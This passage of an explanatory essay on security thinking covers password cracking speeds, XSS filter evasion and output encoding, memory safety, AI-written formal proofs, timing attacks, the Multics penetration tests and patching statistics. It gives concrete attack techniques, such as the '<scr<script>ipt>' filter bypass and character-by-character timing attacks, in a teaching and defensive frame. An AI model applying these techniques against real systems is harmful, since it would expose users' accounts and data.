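The claim about entropy fails the check if users choose their own passwords. Kaspersky's *Cracked in under a minute* describes a test of leaked passwords, hashed with the old, fast function MD5, against a single Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card. TechSpot reports that 48% of the passwords were cracked within a minute. That card model can compute about 220 billion MD5 hashes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers*. If every password had been chosen at random with 50 bits of entropy, a minute at that speed would have cracked only about 1% of them. Leaked passwords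 may not be typical, but the gap is so large that a designer should not believe "every password has at least 50 bits" unless her system generates the passwords.

Even if it does, the story still rests on a hidden assumption that every guess has to go through the login page. All three of Coral's facts about guessing concern that page, so they would remain true but protect no one if an attacker stole the file of hashes. The attacker could then guess on her own computer, without waiting a second between attempts. At 10^10 guesses a second, she would try all 2^50 passwords in about 31 hours, and on average she would need half that.

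Ten billion guesses a second is modest for a fast hash function. The table gives measured speeds on one RTX 5090 and the time needed to try all 2^50 passwords at each speed. The first three speeds come from the tests in Tom's Hardware, and the last comes from *RTX 5090 Bcrypt speeds*, posted by maxdha (2025) on a password-cracking forum.

| Hash function | Guesses per second | Time to try 2^50 passwords |
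|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 219.5 billion | 85 minutes |
| SHA-256 | 27.7 billion | 11 hours |
| bcrypt, benchmark setting | 305,000 | 117 years |
| bcrypt, 1,024 rounds | 9,900 | about 3,600 years |

MD5 and SHA-256 are fast because programs also use them to check large files. Bcrypt is deliberately slow. It repeats its work many times, and the designer sets the number. A user logging in hardly notices the delay from one slow hash, but an attacker faces that delay with every guess. NIST advises sites to set the number of repetitions as high as they can without hurting performance, and to raise it as computers get faster.

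Slow hashing limits how fast an attacker can guess when the login page's speed limit no longer does. The limit depends on how much hardware the attacker has, since a thousand cards would cut 3,600 years to less than four. Slow hashing also does little for weak passwords. Even at 9,900 guesses a second, an attacker can try the half million most common passwords against an account in under a minute.

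Salts also matter. If the attacker had a million unsalted SHA-256 hashes of random 50-bit passwords, she would expect her first match after about 2^50 / 10^6, or 1.1 billion, guesses, which would take one card about a twentieth of a second.

Coral's example leaves out the stolen file, although she designed the hashed file earlier in the conversation because somebody might read it. Neutral facts are easier to check than "too hard to guess", but the exercise doesn't show which facts are missing. The designer has to notice that all her claims about guessing describe the login page, and ask what happens elsewhere. She might then notice that the story also depends on the attacker having to guess. NIST points out that keystroke-recording software and fake login pages work just as well on long passwords as on short ones.

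When Yudkowsky tried the exercise for AGI, he wanted to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a claim about which settings of a neural network the training process can reach and what all of those settings have in common. He admits that his draft still contains too much goal-laden language. By contrast, Coral described the password problem in terms of seconds, connections and bits within a few exchanges.

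### Are these really two levels?

Amber is not convinced that security mindset and ordinary paranoia are different kinds of thinking. She sees hashing a password as cleverer than hiding a key, but in the same way. On that view, people range continuously from the happy innocent to the best security designer, and Coral has divided that range in two.

Coral replies that real-world categories are often fuzzy, and that the distinction remains whether Amber calls it qualitative or quantitative. She guesses that whoever popularised password rules about capitals and digits was reasoning differently from whoever thought of measuring entropy. This is weak evidence, because a programmer who understood entropy might still have required a capital and a digit. A few lines of code can check for them, but nobody has an easy way to measure the entropy of a password that a person made up.

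The distinction is easier to defend for measures than for people. For any measure, the designer can ask whether her safety story still depends on the assumption that worried her. After Amber hides the key, it still depends on the disk being unreadable, but after Coral hashes the passwords, it doesn't. Anyone can apply this test to someone else's idea, so it doesn't depend on cleverness. Many useful measures only change a quantity, though. Slow hashing makes each guess take more computation, but a designer who doubles the number of rounds has not moved to a deeper level of thought.

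People are harder to sort into the two mindsets because the same person can show both, even if Coral is right that the deeper skill is a rare talent. OpenBSD's developers had fixed the bug Core reported by Monday 26 February 2007, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous, but that Wednesday they were explaining why it probably wasn't.

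## What does a fundamentally secure design look like, and what does it still assume?

By hashing the passwords, Coral stopped relying on one assumption about one file. Engineers have sometimes done the same on a much larger scale by removing a whole bug class, a family of vulnerabilities with one cause. They know how to do this for injected code and most memory errors. In 2026, AI made mathematical proof practical for ordinary software libraries. All of these designs still rest on assumptions, and an attacker who can't get past the design will target those next.

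### A customer's name that runs as a program

A web page mixes text for people to read with commands for the browser, and the character `<` marks the start of a command. Suppose a shop's website pastes each customer's name into the page above her reviews. If a customer enters a short program between script tags instead of a name, the browser of anyone who reads her review will run it, and the program can act through that reader's accounts. Security people call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

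A security engineer who posts on LessWrong as elspood tested one organisation's site every year and reported the same XSS flaw in the same form each time. The client's programmers responded to each report by writing a more complicated filter that blocked the attack elspood had just shown them. The next year elspood used an attack the filter didn't match.

Such attacks are easy to find. If a filter deletes `<script>`, an attacker can type `<scr<script>ipt>`, because deleting the inner tag joins the outer pieces into a new one. If the programmers repeat the deletion until no script tags remain, she can use an image tag that tells the browser to run her program when the image fails to load.

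The correct fix is output encoding. Before inserting the name into the page, the site replaces every `<` with `&lt;`, a code that browsers display as an angle bracket but never treat as the start of a command. In the ordinary text of a page, a browser starts a command only at `<`, so no encoded name can start one. The programmers can use output encoding without knowing any attacks, whereas a filter's author can only say that it stops the attacks she has thought of.

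Elspood calls the encoding context-sensitive because it has to suit its place in the page. Inside a quoted value, such as a link's address, the dangerous character is the quotation mark, because it ends the value and lets the attacker add instructions after it. The argument that the site is safe therefore still depends on programmers having chosen the right encoding at every point where the site inserts text. A large site may have thousands of such points, and forgetting one is enough to leave the site vulnerable.

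elspood therefore spent years looking for fixes that would make it impossible for a developer to introduce a given class of flaw. For XSS, the usual method is a page-building tool that encodes everything by default, so that reviewers need to check only the tool and the few places where somebody has switched the encoding off. elspood found fixes that worked at scale for only about 80% of web application vulnerabilities. That is one practitioner's estimate, but it comes from someone who was trying to remove them all.

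elspood doesn't think the lists of attacks were a waste of effort, either. The industry needed a great many examples of XSS before people stopped trying to clean the input and began to encode the output. If that is how deeper fixes usually emerge, ordinary paranoia supplies some of the evidence that deep security needs. AI agents that read strangers' text have a harder version of the problem, because no character reliably tells a language model where instructions begin.

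### What a memory-safe language rules out

One success elspood describes is the disappearance of buffer overflows from web applications once developers no longer had access to the functions that manage memory. Operating system developers can't give up that access so easily.

In the older languages C and C++, a program may set aside 16 bytes for a name and then write 20. The last four bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take over the program. In a related error, a program gives back memory but keeps using it after another part has stored something else there.

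Rust, a newer language, gives programmers similar control but rules out both errors in ordinary code. A program that tries to write past the end of a list stops instead of overwriting the memory next to it. The compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after giving it back. Programmers still make these mistakes, but they lead to an error message or a crash instead of giving an attacker a way in.

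Google has published some of the best data on the effect. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that in 2025 they made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, while leaving much of the old code in place.

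Android contains about five million lines of Rust, in which Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability. Vander Stoep therefore estimates 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The estimate is loose because it rests on one flaw. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one observed flaw is compatible with an expected number as high as 4.7, or nearly one per million lines, which is still about a thousand times lower than the figure for C and C++. A more serious objection is that the Rust code is newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but it would need to contain about 5,000 of them to match the C and C++ rate.

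These figures also weaken the usual excuse for insecure code, that security slows programmers down. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. The comparison covers changes of similar size by overlapping groups of engineers, so differences in skill probably don't explain the whole gap.

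Rust's guarantee doesn't fully cover code that programmers mark as "unsafe", where they can do things the compiler can't check. An operating system needs some unsafe code to communicate with hardware and with older code. About 4% of Android's Rust code is unsafe. The one flaw Google found was in unsafe code, in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before release. The flaw would have been unexploitable anyway, because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that cause a crash when a program writes to them.

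Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind a language for machine-checked proofs, attribute about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the wider Rust ecosystem to unsafe code. That figure and Google's 4% describe different bodies of code, but together they suggest that much of the remaining danger is in a small part of the program that programmers have already labelled, which gives reviewers a guide they lack in C.

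The safety argument also assumes that the compiler enforces the language's rules correctly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers found new bugs in the Rust compiler and in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before the kernel runs them. A bug in such a checker can matter more than one in an ordinary program because it can affect everyone who relies on the checker.

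### Proving that a program cannot crash

A compiler checks a fixed set of fairly simple rules, whereas in **formal verification** engineers choose the rule themselves. They write a specification, a mathematical statement of how the program must behave, and prove that every possible run satisfies it. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

Formally verifying software used to take enormous effort. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of C. Proving it correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

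Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software on randomly altered inputs. Each test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to a library, which is supposed to handle any string without crashing. Claude turned these tests into specifications, and a proof has to cover every possible string rather than only those OSS-Fuzz has time to try.

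EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that 239 of these test programs exit normally on any input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). There are over 10^150,000,000 possible inputs below that size, vastly more than Coral's 10^2408.

The work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. According to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, one bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Another depended on the order of a program's operations on its open files. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

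The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone will read. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this wouldn't matter, because the checker rejects an invalid proof no matter how the AI produced it. That is right as long as the checker is sound, but a long search may find a bug in the checker instead of a real proof.

The usual precaution is to keep the critical part of the checker small and to write it more than once. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that Lean, a widely used checker, has had bugs, but programmers have written its core in several languages and can compare the results. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries went through a different checker, Rocq.

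The property is narrow. An image library that always returned the wrong picture would still satisfy it, provided that it didn't crash. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs for RISC-V chips in a simulated Linux environment, and most laptops and phones use other chips. They concern the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. But a developer who compiles the same library for a laptop gets different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. They also don't cover parts of the library that the test program never calls.

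In the LessWrong post, elspood argued that real assurance requires formal proofs and that such proofs are "provably impossible", citing the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. But engineers only need a proof about the program they are shipping, and they can rewrite that program if it is too hard to analyse. The 123 libraries suggest that elspood was too pessimistic about ordinary software, though following the post's advice to avoid complexity still makes proofs easier to find.

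A proof sometimes doesn't quite match the program that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model wrote a particular reply. FlashProve exists as a research paper, a protocol that its developers proved correct in Lean, and the running code. The developers don't promise that the three agree, so somebody has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. The component that generates the evidence has no formal proof.

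Other engineers prove that their code meets a specification, not just that it won't crash. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes new code for the cryptographic library used in Windows and Azure. Microsoft writes the code in safe Rust, which rules out most memory errors, and proves in Lean that it computes what the published standard requires. The proof can't show that the standard itself is secure.

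### Ciphers with nothing to hide but the key

People trust a cryptographic standard partly because its design is public. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. This is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes but may need years to replace a stolen design. Publishing the design also lets strangers look for flaws before anyone relies on it.

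Designers who depend on secrecy often make their ciphers complicated, hoping to confuse attackers. Arbital cites the German Enigma machine as a warning. In 1926 its makers added a reflector, which sent each letter back through the wheels. This scrambled the message further, but it also meant that no letter could be encrypted as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a particular 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the encrypted text and reject any position where a letter matched. A wrong position has a (25/26)^20 chance of showing no match, so this test alone eliminates about 54% of wrong positions.

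Modern cryptographers try to make a cipher's security depend on one clearly stated mathematical problem. Ideally, they prove that anyone who could break the cipher could use the same method to solve the problem. This kind of proof, called a **reduction**, replaces a vague claim that the cipher is strong with a precise claim that the problem is hard.

RSA, which protects much of the internet, comes close to this ideal. Part of its public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages. But nobody has proved that every way of breaking RSA requires factoring, or that factoring is hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could factor the product fairly quickly.

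The main evidence for the assumption is that many capable people have tried to factor such numbers and failed. That is much better evidence than a clean record on random inputs. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that only attempts to break ciphers with the best AI models would make people trust cryptography more. By the same reasoning, the value of a cipher's record is limited by the ability of the best attacker who has tried to break it.

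### A proved program in a fortress

Arbital describes a fictional builder who did nearly everything right and still lost his password. His program performs a dangerous action only if it receives the correct password, a string of 20 random characters. It answers "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to anything else. He proves mathematically that the program can't act without the password and can't give any other answer. He inspects the chip's transistors under a microscope and puts the machine in a fortress, behind a door with 12 locks, with its own power supply and a single network cable. Explosives will destroy the machine if anyone breaks through the walls.

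A cryptographer tells him that the password is probably easy to steal through the cable. The program compares a guess with the real password one character at a time and stops at the first difference, so a guess takes slightly longer to reject if its first character is right. In a **timing attack**, an attacker can try every possible first character, keep the one that takes longest to get a "Nope", and then move on to the second.

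A 20-character password that uses the 95 characters on a standard keyboard has 95^20, or about 4 × 10^39, possible values. An attacker who can find the characters one at a time needs at most 95 × 20 = 1,900 different guesses. She must send each guess many times, because network delays vary by far more than the timing difference she is trying to measure.

The cryptographer proposes sampling a million guesses, which may be too few. Averaging a million timings reduces the random variation a thousandfold, so delays that vary by 100 microseconds would still leave an uncertainty of about a tenth of a microsecond. A modern processor can compare two characters in roughly a nanosecond, a hundredth of that uncertainty. The attacker would probably need a connection on the same local network or some way to slow the machine down, and the cryptographer does suggest putting it under heavy load. A limit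 of one guess per second would also stretch the attack to 60 years, since it requires 1,900 guesses repeated a million times each.

Real systems have had larger leaks. Some early Unix computers ran their slow password calculation only if the login name existed, so an attacker could tell from a quick refusal that the account didn't exist. In 2003, researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on web servers that used SSL, then the standard way to encrypt web traffic.

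The builder correctly proved that every reply was either "Yep" or "Nope", but he needed to prove that a wrong guess reveals nothing about the password except that the guess was wrong. More exactly, for any two possible passwords p and q, and any guess g that matches neither, everything an attacker can observe when she sends g must be the same whether the real password is p or q. A violation shows up only when someone compares two runs, so the builder could have inspected every "Nope" separately without finding anything wrong.

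Engineers can fix this leak by making the program compare all 20 characters every time. But "everything an attacker can observe" may also include the chip's power consumption and the radio waves it gives off. Arbital notes that a computer can send signals on mobile phone frequencies just by accessing its memory in certain patterns. Before anyone can prove that nothing leaks, somebody has to list the ways information could get out. Making that list takes the same imagination as ordinary paranoia, and the list can be incomplete in the same way.

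A test in Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) suggests that much depends on stating the right property. The paper covers bugs in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work, often without causing a crash or memory error. The researchers collected 21 known examples, including eight from the Rust library image-png, and gave Claude Mythos 5 the unpatched source code.

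Help Net Security reports that the model found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing the code and eight by attempting informal proofs that the code was correct. When the researchers also specified which rule to check, it found 20 by review and all 21 by informal proof. Fuzzing with the model's help found none without the rule and one with it. The model may have memorized some of the older bugs in training, but that would have helped in both conditions, so it doesn't easily explain the improvement.

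People may therefore still have the harder part of the job even when proofs are easy to produce. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone must write down how an application should behave before an AI can verify that it does, and that its designers can't foresee everything real users will do with it.

### The December 2026 findings

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that some of the cryptography now in use on the internet is weaker than people had believed. Each company had discovered this independently in recent months while testing AI models it hadn't released. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed", so fixing bugs in the code won't remove them. The companies say the findings aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, newer ciphers that NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both plan to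 move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms or estimate the cost of an attack. The companies are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders can't tell whether an attack that would once have taken the age of the universe would now take a thousand years or a month. The US government's comments don't answer this question either. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". On the same day, the NSA and two other offices said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems.

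The secrecy may give defenders time to switch, but it also prevents most cryptographers from checking the results or working out which other systems share the weakness. We can't use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide whether the companies were right, because he argued for designs that can survive publication, and these designs apparently can't.

Even without the details, the announcement shows that a precise assumption can survive years of public attack and still be weaker than people believed. The old ciphers had withstood human attackers with the tools available to them, but a new kind of searcher has now found something those attackers missed.

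The replacement ciphers rest on assumptions too. The two best-known post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are secure only if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's 30 November announcement of a quantum algorithm, also found with unreleased models, that solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Researchers told NPR that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

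Nobody can use that attack, but Anthropic said it lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices, on which both standards rely. A structured lattice follows an algebraic pattern, so designers can store it in less space, but they must also assume that the pattern doesn't help an attacker. Unstructured lattices avoid that assumption, and Anthropic's other papers increased its confidence in them, but their keys are much larger. A public key takes 1,184 bytes in the middle version of ML-KEM and 15,632 bytes in the comparable version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme.

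Cryptographers who reviewed the lattice work advised continuing the move to the new standards. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* says they also recommended using hybrids, which combine ciphers based on different kinds of mathematics. An attacker has to break every cipher in a well-made hybrid, so its designer only has to assume that at least one of the underlying problems is hard.

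They also want systems whose owners can replace a cipher quickly, which is easier when the owners know which ciphers they use. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the NSA told owners of sensitive government systems to inventory their ciphers. It gave priority to the hardware components that determine which software a machine may trust when it starts up, because owners may be unable to update these after purchase. The NSA also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and a new cipher in 2027 won't protect anything they copied in 2026.

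## Why do patches fail against strong attackers, and when do they work?

Most software is neither proven correct nor written in a memory-safe language, so its owners rely on patching each flaw when somebody finds it. According to *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994), computer security began this way. Analysts broke into a system, repaired the flaws they had used and tried again, in most cases without ever finishing. This method was known as "penetrate and patch".

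### 250 repairs and another break-in

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and asked a panel of experts how to do it safely. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), concluded that the operating systems of the day couldn't keep a hostile user away from other people's files. Their designers had built controls against accidents and dismissed deliberate attack as unrealistic for commercial customers.

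Some organisations tested their systems with "tiger teams", experts who tried to break in. The panel knew of no team that had failed, but it still thought the tests had limited value. A test can reveal a flaw but can't show that a system is secure, because a team might fail only because it wasn't good enough.

The panel also reported that after one successful break-in, the system's user and its manufacturer spent 10 to 15 person-years over six months making and testing more than 250 changes to the operating system. In a second exercise, attackers broke into the repaired system with less than one person-week of work. At 50 working weeks a year, the repair took at least 500 times as much work as the second attack.

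James Anderson's panel estimated that, in general, breaking into an unrepaired system would cost an attacker less than $3,000. Repairing the system's known flaws would cost about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to $8,000, because at least one unknown flaw would remain and a skilled person could find it within three months. For about $10 million, the owner could redesign the whole system and block the attacker completely. These figures are guesses by people who wanted the Air Force to pay for such a redesign, and no redesigned system yet existed to test. The 250 repairs are better evidence, though they come from a single system.

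The panel called patching "futile" for this purpose and proposed a **reference monitor**, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program. Users must not be able to tamper with it, programs must not be able to bypass it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. One operating system the panel examined failed the last condition because the part that would have had to do the checking had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

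### Multics

Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, then examined Multics, which they considered the most secure operating system on the market. According to *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), which reprints their 1974 findings, the Air Force had proposed a project to improve Multics, but Honeywell, the manufacturer, had declined because it thought Multics was already secure enough. Karger and Schell set out to find one vulnerability in the hardware, one in the software and one in the operating procedures.

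They found all three, and two more in the software. The work took about 257 hours and $1,560 of computer time. They thought a recent computer science graduate with nine months' experience programming Multics could have done it.

The testers found the hardware flaw while looking for random failures. They had written a program that tried one operation a minute to see whether the hardware's security checks still worked. It recorded no failed component in 1,100 hours, but while experimenting with it, the testers noticed that a certain arrangement of instructions let a user read or change data without permission. Honeywell indicated that its engineers had introduced the error while modifying MIT's machine and had then made the same modification at every other site.

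Honeywell's next model fixed all the flaws that Karger and Schell had reported but had new ones. The first time an Air Force analyst logged in, one of their tests crashed it. They found another flaw, confirmed it and learned to exploit it in under five hours. In September 1973 they demonstrated it by making an unauthorised message appear on the operator's console at Honeywell's plant in Phoenix. Honeywell didn't work out how until the following March.

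A patch can also arrive too late, because an attacker who has used a flaw once can install a **trap door**, a hidden way back in that still works after the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Karger and Schell made one that opened only with a 72-bit password. Ordinary testing would not have triggered it, since there are about 4.7 × 10^21 such passwords. They also put a harmless trap door in the copy of Multics that programmers at MIT used to prepare new versions, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. Nobody noticed the trap door until about a year after their report came out, although the report contained a hint.

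Like the panel, they concluded that the Air Force needed to rebuild the system around a security kernel, a small core that people could verify. Work on a kernel for Multics began, but the Air Force ordered it to stop in August 1976, so nobody got to compare a patched Multics with a rebuilt one. The later proof of seL4 shows that engineers can verify a kernel.

### Anderson's million bugs

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains statistically why penetrate and patch fails. Anderson imagined a large product such as Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. The attacker, Paddy, works for the IRA in his spare time and wants the British Army's list of informers in Belfast. He can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who defends the army's computers, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied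 governments, and benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

With a million bugs that each take a billion hours, a tester finds one bug per 1,000 hours on average. Paddy therefore finds about one in a year and Brian about 10,000. But Brian has to have found Paddy's bug. If a bug takes M hours to find on average, someone who tests for T hours finds it with probability

1 − e^(−T/M),

and for Brian this is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. He has tested 10,000 times as much as Paddy and will still almost certainly lose.

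The paper gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but those figures would require 100 million hours. The error understates Anderson's case. He wrote that Brian would find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On his inputs, Brian would have only about a 10% chance of having found that first bug by then.

Ross Anderson considered the objection that most bugs have nothing to do with security. If only 1% do, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100 helpers or a market where he can trade flaws with other attackers. That is still far less than Brian, the defender, has. Anderson thought Brian would have a better chance if one fix could remove a large share of the flaws at once, as when a new compiler prevents a whole class of bugs, or if the part of the system that matters for security were small enough to search completely. He doubted that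 software companies would choose the second option, because a strict core makes work harder for application developers, and a platform needs them to succeed.

Brian would be worse off in practice than in the model, which treats every fix as perfect, because real fixes often aren't. He would also be reporting about 27 bugs a day, and Anderson joked that Microsoft would soon stop reading his messages.

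### Patches that miss the cause

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws in popular software, counts **zero-days**, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. It also checks whether each one resembles a previously reported flaw.

*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021) reports that six of that year's 24 zero-days were variants of earlier vulnerabilities. For some of the six, attackers had needed to change only a line or two of an earlier exploit. Stone (2022) counted at least nine variants among the 18 zero-days exploited in 2022 up to mid-June, and four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021. For the whole of 2022, Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) reports 17 variants among 41 zero-days.

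An image flaw in FreeType, a library that draws fonts, remained after a reasonable patch. A font can contain small pictures, each stored with its width and height. FreeType shortened these numbers from 32 bits to 16 before working out how much memory to set aside, but used the full numbers when it copied the picture in. In 2014, after a Project Zero researcher reported a related flaw in the same function, the developers added a check that rejected any picture more than 32,767 pixels wide or tall, but they applied it to the shortened numbers. A width of 65,537, for example, becomes 1 when cut to 16 bits, so it passes, and FreeType then copies 65,537 columns into space for one. Attackers used this flaw in 2020 against Android phones, iPhones and Windows computers. The new patch made nearly the same check a few lines earlier, on the full numbers.

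JScript, an old part of Internet Explorer, regularly reclaims memory that a program has finished with, but it failed to keep track of certain variables, so it could reclaim memory that was still in use. One group of attackers exploited this kind of flaw in December 2018 and again, through a different variable, in September 2019. Microsoft's September patch didn't stop the demonstration program that came with the bug report, so Microsoft issued another in November. In January 2020 the same attackers exploited another variable. They used the same method for all four exploits, which saved them most of the work after the first.

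Stone calls a patch correct if nobody can exploit the vulnerability any more, and comprehensive if it covers every place where the same mistake occurs. Many developers block only the route the sample attack took. They may also accidentally undo a good fix. Developers fixed a flaw in WebKit, Apple's browser engine, in 2013 but reintroduced it in 2016, and attackers were using it in 2022.

She recommends finding out what caused a flaw before fixing it, searching for similar mistakes elsewhere, and showing the draft patch to the person who reported the problem. This takes time, and the developer's employer may prefer to close the report. On LessWrong, elspood recalls that one company threatened to fire any developer who marked a security defect as closed without fixing it, which suggests some had been doing so.

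These counts don't show that most patches are bad, because Project Zero starts from successful attacks and looks back for related flaws. Patches that worked never enter the figures. Variants may also be overrepresented, since defenders who know one exploit recognise its relatives more easily. Stone personally doubted that anyone had used one of the six variants from 2020, a Firefox flaw. Without it, that year's share falls from 25% to 22%. The figures do establish that attackers save effort by reading old bug reports. Fixing the cause of a bug removes that advantage, so a large part of the problem lies in how people patch, which they could improve.

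### Dense bugs or sparse ones

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that even perfect patches are of little use if the supply of bugs is endless. A patch protects people only if an attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw, but publishing the patch reveals the flaw to every attacker before many users have installed the fix. In Anderson's example, Paddy, the attacker, finds one bug a year, and there is a one in a million chance that it is a particular bug Brian has just fixed. If real software were like that, announcing the bug could easily do more harm than good. Rescorla examined records of reported vulnerabilities and found no clear sign that years of searching were using up the supply.

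The following year Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found such a sign in OpenBSD. For *Milk or Wine* (2006), they traced each vulnerability reported over seven and a half years to the version that had introduced it, so they could separate old code from new. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer vulnerabilities in the old code as time went on. The decline was slow, since half of the old vulnerabilities that people eventually reported had survived at least 2.6 years into the study. OpenBSD's developers also audit their code far more than most, so the result may show the best that patching can achieve. But Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, even though Google left much of its old code in place.

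Anderson's model can produce either result, depending on how much the defender searches. The table keeps his million bugs and changes only Brian's hours.

| Brian's hours of testing | Share of bugs he fixes | Bugs left | Hours an attacker then needs to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 990,000 | 1,010 |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 905,000 | 1,100 |
| 1 billion | 63% | 368,000 | 2,700 |
| 10 billion | 99.995% | 45 | 22 million |

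Brian gains very little from the first hundredfold increase in his effort, because Paddy needs less than three times as long as before to find a bug. The next tenfold increase leaves 10^6 × e^(−10), or about 45 bugs, and Paddy, working 1,000 hours a year, would need 22,000 years to find one. So whether bugs are dense or sparse depends on how much searching is done. Someone who had seen only the first two rows would conclude, as the 1972 panel did, that patching is futile.

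To tell which row a real product is in, we can check how often separate searchers find the same bug. If two attackers each found 1,000 bugs at random among a million, they would have about one in common on average. Google's 2022 data suggest more overlap than that. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* quotes Stone as saying that attackers were more often using the same vulnerabilities as each other, and that fixing one attacker's zero-day was increasingly likely to break another's exploit. This is good evidence for patching, because Rescorla's objection depended on such coincidences being rare.

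Two independent searches of a program can show roughly how many bugs it has, by the same reasoning biologists use to count fish. Suppose the first search finds 271 bugs and the second finds 200, including 100 that the first also found. The first search found half of the second's bugs, so it probably found about half of all the bugs, which puts the total at about 271 × 200 / 100, or 542. The estimate is too low if both searchers tend to notice and miss the same kinds of bugs, as two people using similar tools probably do.

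### What AI found in 2026

Rescorla (2026) reports in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that, according to Mozilla, Anthropic's Claude Mythos found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anthropic says the model also found previously unknown flaws in every other major browser. Browser makers have patched their products for decades and pay outsiders to find flaws, so one might have expected few undiscovered flaws to remain.

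The flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD complicates Ozment and Schechter's result in the same way. It was 27 years old, so it was in the system for most of the period they studied. They could count only reported flaws, and the rate of reports can fall even if the system still contains flaws that nobody at the time could find.

Rescorla cites an argument by Mozilla's Bobby Holley that defects are finite, so developers with AI tools can eventually remove them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen but expects attackers to stay ahead in the short term, because they have similar tools and will often find the same flaws before anyone deploys a patch. He doesn't see Firefox as a counterexample, because Mozilla had Mythos before the public did. Holley's conclusion also doesn't follow from defects being finite, since Anderson's million bugs were finite too.

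It is uncertain how much AI has improved the search for flaws. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but thought the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

### If both sides search harder

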